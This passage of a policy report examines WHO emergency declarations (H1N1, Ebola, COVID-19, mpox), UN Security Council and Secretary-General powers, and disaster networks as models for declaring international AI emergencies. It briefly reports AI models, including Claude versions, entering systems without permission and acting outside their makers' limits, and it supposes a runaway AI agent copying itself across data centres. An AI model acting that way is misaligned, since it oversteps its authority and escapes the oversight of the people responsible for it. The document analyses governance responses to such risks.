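Most of the later controversy concerned WHO's move on 11 June to the top phase of a separate scale for pandemic influenza. The scale measured how widely a virus had spread, not how ill it made people, and most H1N1 patients recovered easily. Some European governments had signed contracts to buy vaccine if WHO announced that phase. France ordered 94 million doses but vaccinated less than a tenth of its population. A later estimate put deaths at about the level of an ordinary flu season, although more of the victims were under 65, so they lost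 more years of life.

In June 2010 the medical journal BMJ and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that three scientists behind WHO's 2004 guidance on flu drugs had taken money from drug manufacturers. WHO had not disclosed the payments and was keeping the names of the Emergency Committee's members secret. In 2011 a review led by the American physician Harvey Fineberg found no evidence that companies had influenced WHO's decisions, but it criticised the secrecy. WHO now publishes the members' names.

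After the backlash, WHO separated countries' own measures from its global flu phases (Zhang and Guo, 2025, *To tier or not to tier*). The vaccine contracts had made WHO's announcement worth a lot of money to manufacturers, so even an honest decision looked suspicious. Governments that attach money to an AI declaration should expect similar suspicion, particularly because many AI experts have worked for AI companies. These experts should disclose those ties before any emergency begins.

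### West African Ebola: months of hesitation

Guinea notified WHO of an Ebola outbreak on 23 March 2014. By the time Director-General Margaret Chan declared an emergency on 8 August, nearly 1,000 people had died and an airline passenger had carried the virus to Nigeria. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,300 people.

The Associated Press obtained internal WHO documents in 2015 showing that officials had discussed a declaration in early June, two months before Chan made one. They worried that it could anger the affected governments, damage their economies and interfere with the Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca. A memo to Chan warned that even convening the committee might look like a hostile act.

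The economic worry had some basis. Nearly a quarter of WHO's members went on to impose travel bans or other measures that WHO had not recommended, and airlines suspended flights, which made it harder to bring in medical staff and supplies. But the place to debate that worry was a committee meeting, which officials put off, so the outside experts had no chance to say whether they thought the danger outweighed the economic damage.

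In 2015, an independent panel chaired by Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam GB, called the delay unjustifiable. Another panel, convened by Harvard University and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, wanted to give the decision to a standing committee protected from political pressure. States left the decision with the Director-General but created a contingency fund that lets WHO spend money on an outbreak before any declaration.

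### Three refusals in the Congo

The next major Ebola outbreak began in 2018 in a conflict zone in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. The committee advised against a declaration in October 2018, April 2019 and June 2019. In 13 earlier refusals on various diseases, committees had said that an event did not meet the conditions for a PHEIC. In October this committee instead said that a PHEIC "should not be declared at this time", and in April it saw "no added benefit" in declaring one, although the Regulations do not make added benefit a condition.

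By June, Ebola had reached Uganda and killed more than 1,400 people. The committee called the outbreak an emergency for the Congo and the region, but judged the overall risk of international spread low and the risk to the Congolese economy high. Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus also said a declaration would be an inappropriate way to raise money.

On 14 July, doctors confirmed a case in Goma, a city of about a million people with an international airport. Tedros declared an emergency three days later, though he still described the outbreak as regional and "by no means a global threat". That one case changed the decision more than hundreds of deaths in smaller towns had. A week after the declaration, the World Bank announced up to $300 million for the response. The bank had already been preparing to help, so the timing does not prove that the declaration led to the money. But the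 earlier refusals to declare an emergency had not obviously helped the Congo.

### A split committee over COVID-19

The committee on COVID-19 had 15 members, according to an account by one of them, *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak* (Jee, 2020). Its vote on 22 January 2020 ended in a tie, the first known, according to Opinio Juris' *The Declaration of a Public Health Emergency of International Concern* (2020). Instead of reaching a decision, members asked the Chinese authorities for more data (Villarreal, 2022). They met again the next day but still could not agree.

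Tedros then travelled to Beijing. He reconvened the committee on 30 January, and this time it advised him to declare an emergency, which he did that day. Confirmed cases had risen from 581 to 7,818 in the week between the meetings. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which WHO's members had requested, concluded in 2021 that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for a declaration by 22 January.

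In June 2020 the Associated Press published details of internal meetings from that January, in which WHO officials complained that China was not sharing enough data. In public, WHO was praising China's openness. Flattery may have been a sensible way to get information from a government that WHO could not compel, but it also gave other governments a misleading picture of how much China was sharing.

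### The response after 30 January

Jee writes that one purpose of the declaration was to alert countries with weak health systems so they could prepare. Few governments, rich or poor, treated it as urgent. The Independent Panel called February 2020 a lost month, and most European governments did not order people to stay at home until March. Taiwan was an exception, but it had begun screening passengers from Wuhan on 31 December, a month before the declaration.

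On 11 March Tedros described COVID-19 as a "pandemic", a word that had no legal effect under the Regulations. Zhang and Guo report that, according to WHO's 2021 review of the Regulations, most countries substantially increased their response only after he used the word. They take this as evidence that it was an effective alarm.

The timing is weaker evidence than they suggest. Cases outside China had increased thirteenfold in the previous two weeks, and Italian hospitals were already overwhelmed, so governments might have acted in mid-March whatever WHO had said. But a formal declaration wasn't enough to make them act in February, so declaring a week earlier would probably have changed little unless governments had already agreed on what to do in response.

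### Mpox and MERS

In 2022, mpox, a viral disease that causes painful sores, spread rapidly in countries where it had been rare. In June the committee advised against declaring an emergency. In July it split, with nine members against and six in favour, but Tedros declared an emergency on 23 July. By then countries had reported more than 16,000 cases, up from about 3,000 at the June meeting.

Committees have also been right not to advise a declaration. The committee on MERS, a coronavirus that has killed about a third of known patients, met ten times between 2013 and 2015 and never advised one. The virus spread in hospitals, including in a large South Korean outbreak in 2015, but not continuously in the wider community, and it has not caused a pandemic since.

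### Declaring before the committee met

The fastest Ebola declaration came in 2026. On 5 May, WHO received an alert about an unknown illness in the Congolese province of Ituri that had killed four health workers within four days. According to WHO (2026), the first 20 samples tested negative for Ebola because the standard test cannot detect Bundibugyo virus, the rare species responsible. A laboratory in Kinshasa identified it on 15 May, about three weeks after the first known patient fell ill.

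Tedros declared an emergency two days later, after consulting the Congolese and Ugandan governments. The Congo had only eight confirmed cases and Uganda two, but there were 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) explains that eight of the first 13 samples, collected from several areas, had tested positive, which pointed to a much larger outbreak. This was the first time a Director-General had declared a PHEIC before convening a committee, according to WHO (2026). The committee met on 19 May and agreed with the decision.

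The same order would suit a fast-spreading AI emergency. But the 2026 outbreak also shows that speed alone can achieve little. By 17 November, the Congo had 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). By then, this was the largest Ebola outbreak in the country's history.

Uganda fared far better under the same declaration. TravelHealthPro's *Ebola disease* reports 20 confirmed cases there, and WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) records that when the committee met in August, Uganda had found no new cases since 16 July. The comparison is imperfect, because Uganda's outbreak began with a few travellers while the Congo's had spread unnoticed for weeks. Fighting in eastern Congo also kept health workers away from patients, and a declaration could not give them safe access.

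### Do committees apply the criteria consistently?

Researchers have read the committees' published statements to test whether the committees consistently apply the three criteria for a PHEIC: an extraordinary event, a risk of international spread and a possible need for coordination. One early analysis found that committees interpreted the criteria vaguely and often failed to say which ones an event had met.

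In *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?*, Hemmat, Amri and Eisenkraft Klein compared the themes in 101 statements from before and after the start of the pandemic. They also found inconsistent reasoning, but committees have explained their reasoning in more detail since COVID-19 and have paid more attention to the three criteria. Hemmat and colleagues recommend a standard interpretation of the criteria and clearer communication.

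Published statements show only the reasons that committees chose to give. A committee that worried about trade but wrote only about the spread of disease would look consistent in a study of those statements. Better statements may therefore reflect better decisions, better drafting or both. WHO could make it easier to tell which by publishing each member's answer on each criterion.

### The argument over a middle level

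Reviewers have disagreed for a decade about adding a warning level below a PHEIC. The Stocking panel proposed one in 2015 and a WHO review committee endorsed the idea in 2016, but WHO left it out of its later plans. The COVID-19 committee revived the idea after finding the choice between an emergency and no emergency too restrictive. The 2021 review concluded that a middle level would have limited practical advantages and would not overcome governments' inaction. A 2023 review added that WHO already sends governments regular updates through its Event Information Site.

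Zhang and Guo side with the later reviews, arguing that a lower alert would not raise awareness or money, since even full declarations often fail to do so. This is a good objection to lower-level AI alerts that only give advice, but it is weaker against alerts that require specific, inexpensive actions, such as searching servers for stray agents. AI also has no equivalent of WHO's long-established updates, so even a simple notice would add something.

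### Money and vaccines

A declaration doesn't automatically release much money, and it doesn't oblige donors to give any. Three days after the 2026 declaration, Tedros announced another $3.4 million from WHO's contingency fund, bringing the total to $3.9 million. That was useful for sending staff and supplies quickly, but far too little to contain an epidemic of this size.

According to IPPS's *Day Zero* (2026), the declaration also started the countdown for the 100 Days Mission, an international effort to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of an emergency. At the time, there was no approved vaccine or treatment for Bundibugyo virus. The hundred days ended on 25 August, and on 27 November WHO (2026) was still calling for faster research. A declaration may help researchers get money and permission for trials, but it cannot make up for years of neglected research.

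Even when a vaccine exists, countries may fail to share it. Zhang and Guo note that declaring mpox an emergency did not lead to fair access. The Congo received its first doses within three weeks of the 2024 declaration, but it got only about 99,000, and Congolese officials had estimated that they needed more than three million. The same problem might arise in an AI emergency if only a few companies had a software fix or a defensive model. Governments would need to decide in advance who receives it first.

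An emergency declaration can also stay in force after it has stopped drawing attention. The polio emergency has lasted more than 12 years, and the committee held its 45th meeting in May 2026, according to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Public Health Emergency Status*. This seems hard to reconcile with the rule that temporary recommendations end by the second annual Assembly after a declaration. The repeated renewals keep pressure on countries where the virus circulates, but few people outside public health know the emergency exists.

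### Travel bans and the cost of reporting

On 17 May 2026, WHO advised that "No country should close its borders" or restrict travel and trade. The next day, the United States announced restrictions on visitors from the Congo, Uganda and South Sudan, according to Scientific American's *U.S. bans travel from three African countries as Ebola outbreak spreads* (2026). WHO had reported no cases in South Sudan in its declaration. Uganda, itself affected, closed its border with the Congo later that month.

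The Sunday Times' *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises* (2026) attributes the new travel measures to WHO's declaration, but governments might have imposed them anyway once they heard about the outbreak. In November 2021, dozens of countries banned flights from southern Africa within days of South African scientists reporting the Omicron variant of COVID-19. The bans didn't require a new WHO declaration, because the COVID-19 emergency was already under way.

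In late May, Tedros warned that travel bans over Ebola could discourage openness about outbreaks, according to Anadolu Agency's *World Health Organisation chief warns countries against travel restrictions due to Ebola* (2026). The Observer, a Ugandan newspaper, published the complaint that Uganda had reported its cases openly and still faced restrictions that harmed its economy.

Nobody can measure the effect precisely, because successful concealment leaves no record. Reporting also brings benefits such as laboratory help and staff, and both the Congo and Uganda reported in 2026 despite the likely harm to themselves. Still, the incentive to report is weak, because the harm to a government comes almost immediately while its neighbours receive much of the benefit.

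A country that reported an AI incident could face similar restrictions. If the United States disclosed that an American model was spreading uncontrollably, other countries might block all American AI services, including safe ones. Judging by past health emergencies, promises not to overreact would help only a little. Letting countries report incidents confidentially at first would help more, and governments could also agree to compensate a country for restrictions they couldn't justify.

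### Politicization or responsible judgement?

Critics say political interests have repeatedly displaced WHO's legal criteria. Opinio Juris argues that the Regulations allow the committee to consider only whether an event meets the definition of a PHEIC. If so, the committee on the Congo exceeded its role when it asked whether a declaration would be useful. Pielke, in *WHO Declarations of Public Health Emergencies Need to Better Use Expert Advice*, quotes the legal scholar David Fidler on the "radical nature of the PHEIC power" and its political and economic effects. On that view, such a power needs to stay within its legal limits.

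Others accept that politics and economics are part of the decision. *What leads to a Public Health Emergency of International Concern?* compares the 2026 Ebola outbreak with a hantavirus outbreak that year, for which WHO did not declare an emergency. Hantavirus spreads poorly between people, which is a sound medical reason for treating the two differently. But the paper finds that declarations also reflect concerns about economic upheaval, political risk and disruption to travel.

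The African Union's health agency, Africa CDC, is more open than WHO about considering politics. It declared a continental emergency over mpox in August 2024, a day before WHO's declaration. Its experts considered economic effects, public concern and political considerations alongside medical evidence, according to *From PHEIC to PHECs*. The agency did not disclose how much weight it gave each factor, so this openness did not make the decision much easier to check.

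A declaration that brought travel bans but no money or staff could leave patients worse off, and an official would be irresponsible to ignore that. The Regulations allow the Director-General to consider interference with international traffic. But under the Annex 2 test, likely travel and trade restrictions are a reason to notify WHO, whereas officials in 2014 and the committee in 2019 treated economic harm as a reason not to declare. Concern about offending a government is also different from concern about patients, and the Regulations do not list it among the factors to consider.

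The West African documents support the charge of politicization better than the Congo refusals do. In 2014 officials worried about how governments would react even to a meeting, whereas in 2019 the committee met and gave an economic reason that others could criticise. The COVID-19 case is harder to judge, because members had incomplete data and the tie may have reflected honest disagreement.

A system for declaring AI emergencies could give the two judgements to different people. Experts would say within hours whether an event met the agreed threshold, without considering who might be embarrassed or lose money. The official would then decide whether a declaration would do more good than harm, and would have to explain any departure from the experts' finding. Parts of that explanation might have to stay confidential for a time. But an official who delayed a declaration to avoid offending Washington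 or Beijing could no longer claim that the experts had found no emergency.

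## The Security Council and the Secretary-General in an emergency

Unlike WHO's Director-General, the UN Security Council can order governments to respond to a danger. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States sit on the Council permanently, and the General Assembly elects the other ten members for two-year terms. Any permanent member can block a decision with its veto. The veto is a serious problem for AI because the United States and China, which develop the most advanced models, both have one.

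### What the UN Charter allows

Under Article 39 of the Charter, the Council must determine that there is a "threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression" before it can use its strongest powers. This determination is probably the closest thing in international law to a general emergency declaration. The Charter doesn't define a threat to the peace, so the Council decides case by case. It has found such threats in civil wars and terrorism, even when no state was about to attack another.

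After making this finding, the Council can recommend or order a response. Article 41 covers measures short of force, such as sanctions and the interruption of "postal, telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication", a phrase that could plausibly cover internet connections and cloud services. If such measures are inadequate, Article 42 permits military force. The Council has no army, so in practice it authorises willing states to act. Force would rarely help against a runaway AI agent, since bombing one data centre would leave copies in others running.

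Article 25 of the UN Charter requires all 193 UN members to carry out the Council's decisions, and Article 103 puts their Charter obligations ahead of those in any other treaty. No other body can bind all of them. On matters of peace and security, the General Assembly can only make recommendations to states. A judgment of the International Court of Justice binds only the states in the case, and the nuclear conventions bind only their parties.

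The Council's orders go to governments, however. In the port example, it could require states to disconnect every machine running the stray agent, but each government would need a national law to make data-centre owners comply. Courts might also review how a government carried out the order, as some have done with Council sanctions.

A decision needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against it. An abstention does not count as a veto. Procedural questions, such as whether to hold a meeting, also need nine votes, but permanent members cannot veto them. In January 2022 Russia tried to stop a meeting about its troops near Ukraine, but ten members voted to go ahead.

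### How fast the Council has acted

The Charter requires the Council to be able to meet at any time, so each member keeps a representative in New York. When Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, the Council demanded its withdrawal the same day and imposed sanctions four days later. The Council has usually responded much more slowly to less conventional dangers.

| Resolution | Subject | Starting point | Adopted | Days |
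| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1373 | Terrorism | Attacks of 11 September 2001 | 28 September 2001 | 17 |
| 1540 | Keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists | US proposal of 23 September 2003 | 28 April 2004 | 218 |
| 2177 | Ebola in West Africa | WHO declaration of 8 August 2014 | 18 September 2014 | 41 |
| 2532 | COVID-19 | WHO declaration of 30 January 2020 | 1 July 2020 | 153 |

Resolution 2177 was the first to call a disease outbreak a threat to international peace and security, and 134 states sponsored it. It urged governments to send medical staff and lift general travel bans, but ordered nothing. Its effect is hard to isolate because the United States had announced two days earlier that it was sending about 3,000 troops to help, and Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon set up the UN's first emergency health mission the same week. The resolution shows that the Council can extend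 "threat to the peace" to a danger that nobody caused deliberately.

On 23 March 2020 Guterres appealed for a worldwide ceasefire during the COVID-19 pandemic, and France and Tunisia drafted a Security Council resolution to support it. The resolution was delayed because China wanted it to mention WHO and the United States, which accused WHO of helping China to hide the outbreak, refused. The Council adopted it 100 days after the appeal, without any mention of WHO. The resolution demanded a halt to fighting in the conflicts on the Council's agenda, but most of them continued. It also described the pandemic only as "likely to endanger" peace, a weaker finding than Article 39 requires.

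A similar argument over terminology could easily hold up a resolution on AI for a week, because the United States prefers the term "super intelligence". Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, note that the American representative was among the few speakers to use it at the Council's September meeting.

Resolutions 1373 and 1540 went much further than the health resolutions because they imposed permanent duties on every state. Under 1373, governments must make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them refuge. Governments also had to report on their progress within 90 days. The resolution created the Council's counter-terrorism machinery, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). Resolution 1540 forbids states to help non-state groups obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and requires states to adopt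 laws and controls to prevent those groups from getting them.

Critics objected that, with Resolution 1373, fifteen governments had legislated for the whole world without negotiating a treaty. The objection had merit, but a treaty would have taken years and would not have bound states that declined to join. The resolution also left terrorism undefined, so governments could apply their new laws to political opponents. A binding resolution on "dangerous AI" would need to define that term precisely.

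Resolution 1540 may already apply to some AI models. It requires governments to control technology that could help someone design or produce nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, if a treaty or a national control list covers that technology. A government that put the files of a particularly dangerous model on its list could therefore argue that the resolution obliged it to guard them, though the resolution doesn't require any government to list a model.

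### The September 2026 meeting on frontier AI

The Council held its first formal meeting on AI only in July 2023, convened by Britain, and its second in December 2024, convened by the United States (Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast*, 2025). South Korea convened another in September 2025, where speakers called AI a "double-edged sword" (United Nations' *Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It*). On 31 December 2025 Slovenia issued a statement on AI and international security, but only France, Denmark and Greece joined it (Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*).

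France used its rotating presidency of the Council to convene a ministerial meeting on frontier AI on 23 September 2026. According to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026), this was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the meeting and later explained why he had called it. In *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle*, Barrot (2026) cites the Hugging Face attack and incidents in which versions of Anthropic's Claude entered a company's systems without permission. He writes that models had acted outside the limits their makers had set, and that it would be naive to think governments knew of every incident.

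According to the Center on International Cooperation, France also argued that AI makes it easier to obtain dual-use expertise (knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses) in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. This is the stronger legal argument because the Council has for decades treated the spread of biological and chemical weapons as a threat to peace. The break-in at Hugging Face harmed one company and would by itself be a weak basis for an Article 39 finding.

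Four outsiders addressed the Council, and all of them wanted better reporting of AI incidents. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, asked for a common definition of an incident and a shared way to report one, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He also called for governments to license frontier AI, and he told the ambassadors that companies can slow down, rejecting their claim that competition prevents it.

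OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for common standards for measuring what models can do, and for fast, accurate systems to report and classify incidents. He also wanted secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could share warnings. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a notification system for incidents that matter to global security. He suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and giving states ways to verify one another's commitments. Hugging Face's Clément Delangue wanted companies to be required to share complete records of what their agents had done.

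These proposals would improve detection and notification, but in the published accounts, none of the four asked for a body that could declare an emergency. Of the governments, China came closest when its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for "emergency response mechanisms" and cross-border cooperation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*. Those mechanisms could be anything from a telephone list to a new agency, but the call is consistent with The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), which describes China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN.

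The United States took the opposite view. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said dialogue about AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He wanted governments to build their own expertise and cooperate by sharing good practice. This position may still leave room for a shared alert, as the US–China channel suggests.

Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said the companies were right in their warnings and that governments could not leave safety to them. He wanted a single set of global standards, but planned to pursue it through the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027. France wanted states to write the rules within the UN. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, Russia's deputy ambassador said that each state should decide its own controls and that any dialogue should be between governments and proceed by consensus. Russia's position on an international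 authority was therefore closer to that of the United States than to China's.

### The November debate

The Council returned to the subject on 24 November, in a debate on resolving conflicts during rapid technological change. Latvia, which held the Council presidency for the first time, had made new technologies a priority (Latvian Foreign Ministry's *Latvia to hold the presidency of the UN Security Council* (2026)), and Latvia's president chaired the debate. Much of it concerned AI in war. India, for example, called for human oversight of AI in armed conflict (Deccan Chronicle's *India Calls for Human Oversight in AI Use During Armed Conflicts* (2026)).

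Guterres asked governments to agree on common baselines for frontier AI systems and common ways to check their risks, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports. He told the Council that it had a "special duty" to stop competition over technology from destabilising international peace, and that the countries with the most advanced AI bore the greatest responsibility.

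Neither the September meeting nor the November debate appears to have produced a resolution or an agreed statement by the Council. The most practical development came between them when, according to Global Issues, an informal group of Council experts on technology, peace and security met for the first time on 18 November. Two months earlier, the Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* had listed the lack of regular access to technical expertise among the Council's main weaknesses on AI. The group could help with that if it meets often and hears from people who test models.

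### When the source of the danger has a veto

An AI emergency would most likely begin with an American or Chinese system. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from votes on settling it peacefully, but not from votes on binding measures under Articles 41 and 42. The United States could therefore veto a finding that an American company's agent threatened the peace, and China could do the same for a Chinese model.

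Suppose the agent in the port example came from a company in California. American diplomats might fear that an Article 39 finding would encourage other governments to block American AI services or seize the company's servers abroad. They might not need to cast a veto. A private threat to oppose the text, which would not appear in the voting record, would probably lead its sponsors to weaken or abandon it, as happened for months with the COVID-19 resolution.

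But a veto isn't certain. A runaway agent would threaten American ports as well, and Washington might want the Council to order all other states to delete their copies of it. Resolutions 1373 and 1540 passed unanimously because all five permanent members feared terrorists. A runaway agent could unite them in the same way if they believed that nobody was directing it.

That belief would be hard to establish quickly. *Aware but Unwired* points out that the Council was designed to deal with identifiable actors and conduct it can attribute to them, and that AI often obscures both. If Beijing suspected that the agent was an American weapon, it might want a resolution that blamed the United States, which Washington would veto. The prospects would be even worse if one of the five governments had built the agent and wanted to hide it.

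The best time for the Council to act is therefore before an incident, when no government is accused. It could adopt a resolution like Resolution 1540 that requires every state to name a contact point for AI incidents and answer urgent questions from other states. Even this looks out of reach while the United States resists global governance of AI. *Aware but Unwired* finds that the permanent members don't agree enough to create a new AI body. It recommends smaller steps, such as regular briefings and clarifying when AI might amount to a threat under Article 39, a question it calls "underdeveloped". Clarifying this would let ambassadors debate the facts of an incident instead of whether the Council should discuss AI at all.

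### The Secretary-General's power to raise a matter

If no government wants to bring an AI incident to the Security Council, the Secretary-General can. Article 99 of the Charter sets a low standard for doing so, since the Secretary-General need only believe that the matter "may threaten" international peace and security. The Council's rules then require its president to call a meeting, and no state can veto the referral.

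Secretaries-General have rarely invoked Article 99 openly. Dag Hammarskjöld did so over the Congo in 1960 and Kurt Waldheim over the American hostages in Iran in 1979. Guterres first invoked it on 6 December 2023, over the war in Gaza. Two days later the Council voted on a ceasefire resolution, which thirteen members supported and the United States vetoed. Invoking Article 99 forced a rapid public discussion but gave Guterres no influence over the vote.

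For AI, the power would be most useful as an alarm. Every government would learn at once from the Secretary-General's letter that a neutral official considered the danger serious, and most of them would have no comparable warning. But the Secretary-General has no inspectors in AI companies and would depend on governments, companies or the press for information. The UN's scientific panel could help assess what they provide, though the panel took about two months to publish its account of the Hugging Face attack. If states ever set up a system for reporting AI incidents to each other, they should also send the most serious reports to the Secretary-General.

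A Secretary-General hoping for a second five-year term might also hesitate to sound an alarm about an American or Chinese company. The Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the Council's recommendation, and the permanent members can veto a candidate. Guterres's successor, who takes office in January 2027, will face that temptation.

### Emergency special sessions

When a veto blocks the Council, the 1950 "Uniting for Peace" resolution allows the General Assembly to hold an emergency special session within 24 hours of a request from nine Council members or a majority of UN members. The Council's vote to request a session is procedural, so no permanent member can veto it. The Assembly can then recommend collective measures, but states may lawfully ignore its recommendations.

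The process can be fairly quick. Russia vetoed a resolution on its invasion of Ukraine on 25 February 2022. Two days later the Council called for an emergency session of the General Assembly, which on 2 March demanded a Russian withdrawal by 141 votes to 5, with 35 abstentions. Russia ignored the demand, but the vote showed how isolated it was.

The Suez crisis of 1956 is a more encouraging precedent. Britain and France, which were about to attack Egypt, vetoed a ceasefire resolution on 30 October. The Assembly met in emergency session and within a week had begun to create the UN's first peacekeeping force, which Egypt agreed to admit. The Assembly could not have ordered anyone to accept the force, and it succeeded largely because the United States was also pressing Britain and France to withdraw.

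In an AI emergency, an Assembly vote could help if most governments were willing to disconnect infected machines and only wanted reassurance that others would too. It would change little if the agent was running mainly in the data centres of the state that had cast the veto. Five days would also be far too slow if the agent was still spreading.

In 2022 the Assembly also decided to debate every veto within ten working days. The permanent member that cast the veto can then defend it in front of the other states or leave it undefended. This may discourage some vetoes, but the debate would come too late to stop a fast-spreading agent.

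### The Emergency Platform

Guterres tried to create a quicker route that did not depend on the Council. In a March 2023 policy brief, he proposed an "Emergency Platform" for complex global shocks, meaning events that severely harm much of the world's population and spread across sectors. His examples included pandemics, major events in outer space and large-scale destructive activity in cyberspace. A runaway AI agent or a failure of the main AI providers could have qualified under the cyberspace example.

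The Platform would have been a set of procedures, not a permanent organisation. The General Assembly would have given the Secretary-General standing authority to activate it after consulting the presidents of the Assembly and the Council and the countries concerned, among others. The Platform would have brought together governments, UN agencies, development banks, companies and outside experts and asked them for specific commitments, but it could not have ordered a state to do anything. It would have run for a limited period, which the Secretary-General could extend.

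In the terms used for health emergencies, the Secretary-General would have both declared the emergency and activated the response. Guterres argued mainly from the example of COVID-19, when WHO handled the disease but no body was responsible for the combined effects on food, schools, trade and debt.

Several governments disliked giving one official this much discretion. They worried that the Secretary-General could activate the Platform without the consent of the states most affected, and that "complex global shock" was vague enough to cover almost any crisis. Others feared the Platform would duplicate the work of existing agencies or intrude on the Council's responsibilities. Some critics in the United States described it as a grab for global emergency powers.

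The last charge was exaggerated, because the Platform's only real power was to convene people. The complaint about vagueness was stronger, because the brief set no measurable threshold and its description of a shock would have left almost everything to the Secretary-General's judgment. WHO's Director-General also has wide discretion, but must apply a legal definition and hear from an expert committee. A proposal with a clear test and a fixed end date might have had a better chance.

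World leaders adopted the Pact for the Future, a broad agreement on reforming international cooperation, in September 2024. Early drafts included emergency platforms, but the final text dropped the name, the standing authority and the prearranged procedures. It kept a definition similar to Guterres's of complex global shocks. The leaders also affirmed the Secretary-General's role in convening states and coordinating the UN's response, and asked for ideas on strengthening that response "within existing authorities" and in consultation with member states.

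The Secretary-General already has the authority to bring people together in an emergency. In March 2022, less than three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Guterres set up a crisis group on food, energy and finance without any new mandate. In the port example, the Secretary-General could likewise invite ministers, cloud companies and AI security institutes to a video call on Tuesday afternoon. But they would have no duty to attend, and nobody would have agreed beforehand on who should be invited, what information they should bring or who would speak for the group afterwards.

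## Disaster networks that respond without a formal declaration

Guterres's Emergency Platform failed partly because governments did not want one official to decide what counted as a global shock. Disaster-response networks mostly avoid this dispute. A flooded country asks for help and others send it, without anyone first deciding that an emergency exists. These activations, which need no declaration, happen well over a hundred times a year.

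A request for aid such as helicopters can be quick because it commits only the country that asks and any country that agrees to help. A WHO declaration is addressed to every government and may set off travel bans, so officials can spend weeks weighing its effects.

### Satellite images

The International Charter "Space and Major Disasters" is an agreement among 17 space agencies and satellite operators to supply free images after a disaster, such as a flood. It has operated since November 2000.

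1. An authorised user, usually a national disaster agency, contacts an operator who is on duty day and night. The agency has already registered, attended a training session and completed a simulation exercise.
2. The operator approves the call and passes it to an on-call officer, who works out which satellites can see the area and sends requests to their owners.
3. The owners supply old and new images.
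4. A project manager and mapping specialists compare the images and produce maps of the flooded streets.

In 2024, calls took about two hours on average to handle, according to the Charter's *Annual Report 2024*. Post-disaster images arrived within six hours in 13 activations and within a day in another 15. The first map arrived within a day in ten activations, but four days was more typical. A call about an oil spill off Trinidad and Tobago was among the slowest to handle because the user had asked for images of a very large area and then could not be reached by phone.

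*1,000 activations for the International Charter* reports that the Charter's members received their 1,000th request on 3 November 2025, after an earthquake in Afghanistan. The new images showed little visible damage, which was useful to know. The busiest year so far in the annual reports was 2024, with 85 activations in 52 countries, according to the *24th Annual Report of the Charter*.

The affected country's authorised user has made only 45% of the requests. The rest came from users in other countries, UN bodies and Sentinel Asia, a regional satellite network. Some were acting for a government that had no direct access. The number of authorised users has nearly doubled since the Charter opened registration to non-members, to 98 in 87 countries, according to the Canadian Space Agency's *A Global Response to Disasters* (2025). Outsiders can make requests because satellites can photograph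 a country without anyone entering it, whereas firefighters and rescue teams need permission to enter.

### The EU Civil Protection Mechanism

The EU Civil Protection Mechanism sends people and equipment. A country that needs help contacts the Emergency Response Coordination Centre in Brussels, which has staff on duty at all hours. The centre passes the request to the 27 EU members and ten other participating states, which offer what they can spare. The requesting country accepts the offers it wants, and the centre coordinates delivery and pays part of the cost. Any country in the world can ask for help, as can the UN. The European Commission counts more than 830 activations since 2001, including 64 in 2025.

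Disaster networks can send help quickly when the request is simple. Eunews (2025) reported that Spain asked for firefighting aircraft on 13 August 2025 and was due to receive two the next day.

A country can also ask for help before a disaster happens. Ukraine did so on 15 February 2022, nine days before Russia's full-scale invasion, to prepare for a large-scale emergency. The centre could start collecting supplies without any official having to declare an emergency, which would have meant saying publicly that an invasion was likely.

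In 2026, the cruise ship MV Hondius docked in Tenerife with a hantavirus outbreak that had killed three people. The centre helped at least ten EU countries bring their citizens home on shared flights and agree on quarantine rules, according to Ball's *Inside the EU's crisis war room*. The centre could act even though WHO never declared an international emergency over hantavirus.

The EU originally relied on whatever its members offered after a disaster, which worked badly when they all faced the same danger. When Italy asked for protective equipment in February 2020, as COVID-19 spread, no EU country at first offered any. The EU had already tried twice to make help more predictable, according to IEMed's *Euro-Mediterranean Cooperation on Natural Disasters*. In 2013 it created a pool of certified teams and equipment that countries commit in advance. In 2019 it added rescEU, a reserve for several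 large disasters at once, which now includes aircraft and medical supplies. The European Emergency Number Association (EENA, 2026) reports that countries also station firefighters where they expect wildfires.

Governments can still be slow to offer help after a fast request. A European Commission evaluation found that the Mechanism missed its targets for response time inside the EU in 2020, 2022 and 2023. Governments took longer to decide what to offer because the requests had become more complicated. Most requests in an AI emergency would be complicated, so governments should decide beforehand what they are willing to lend.

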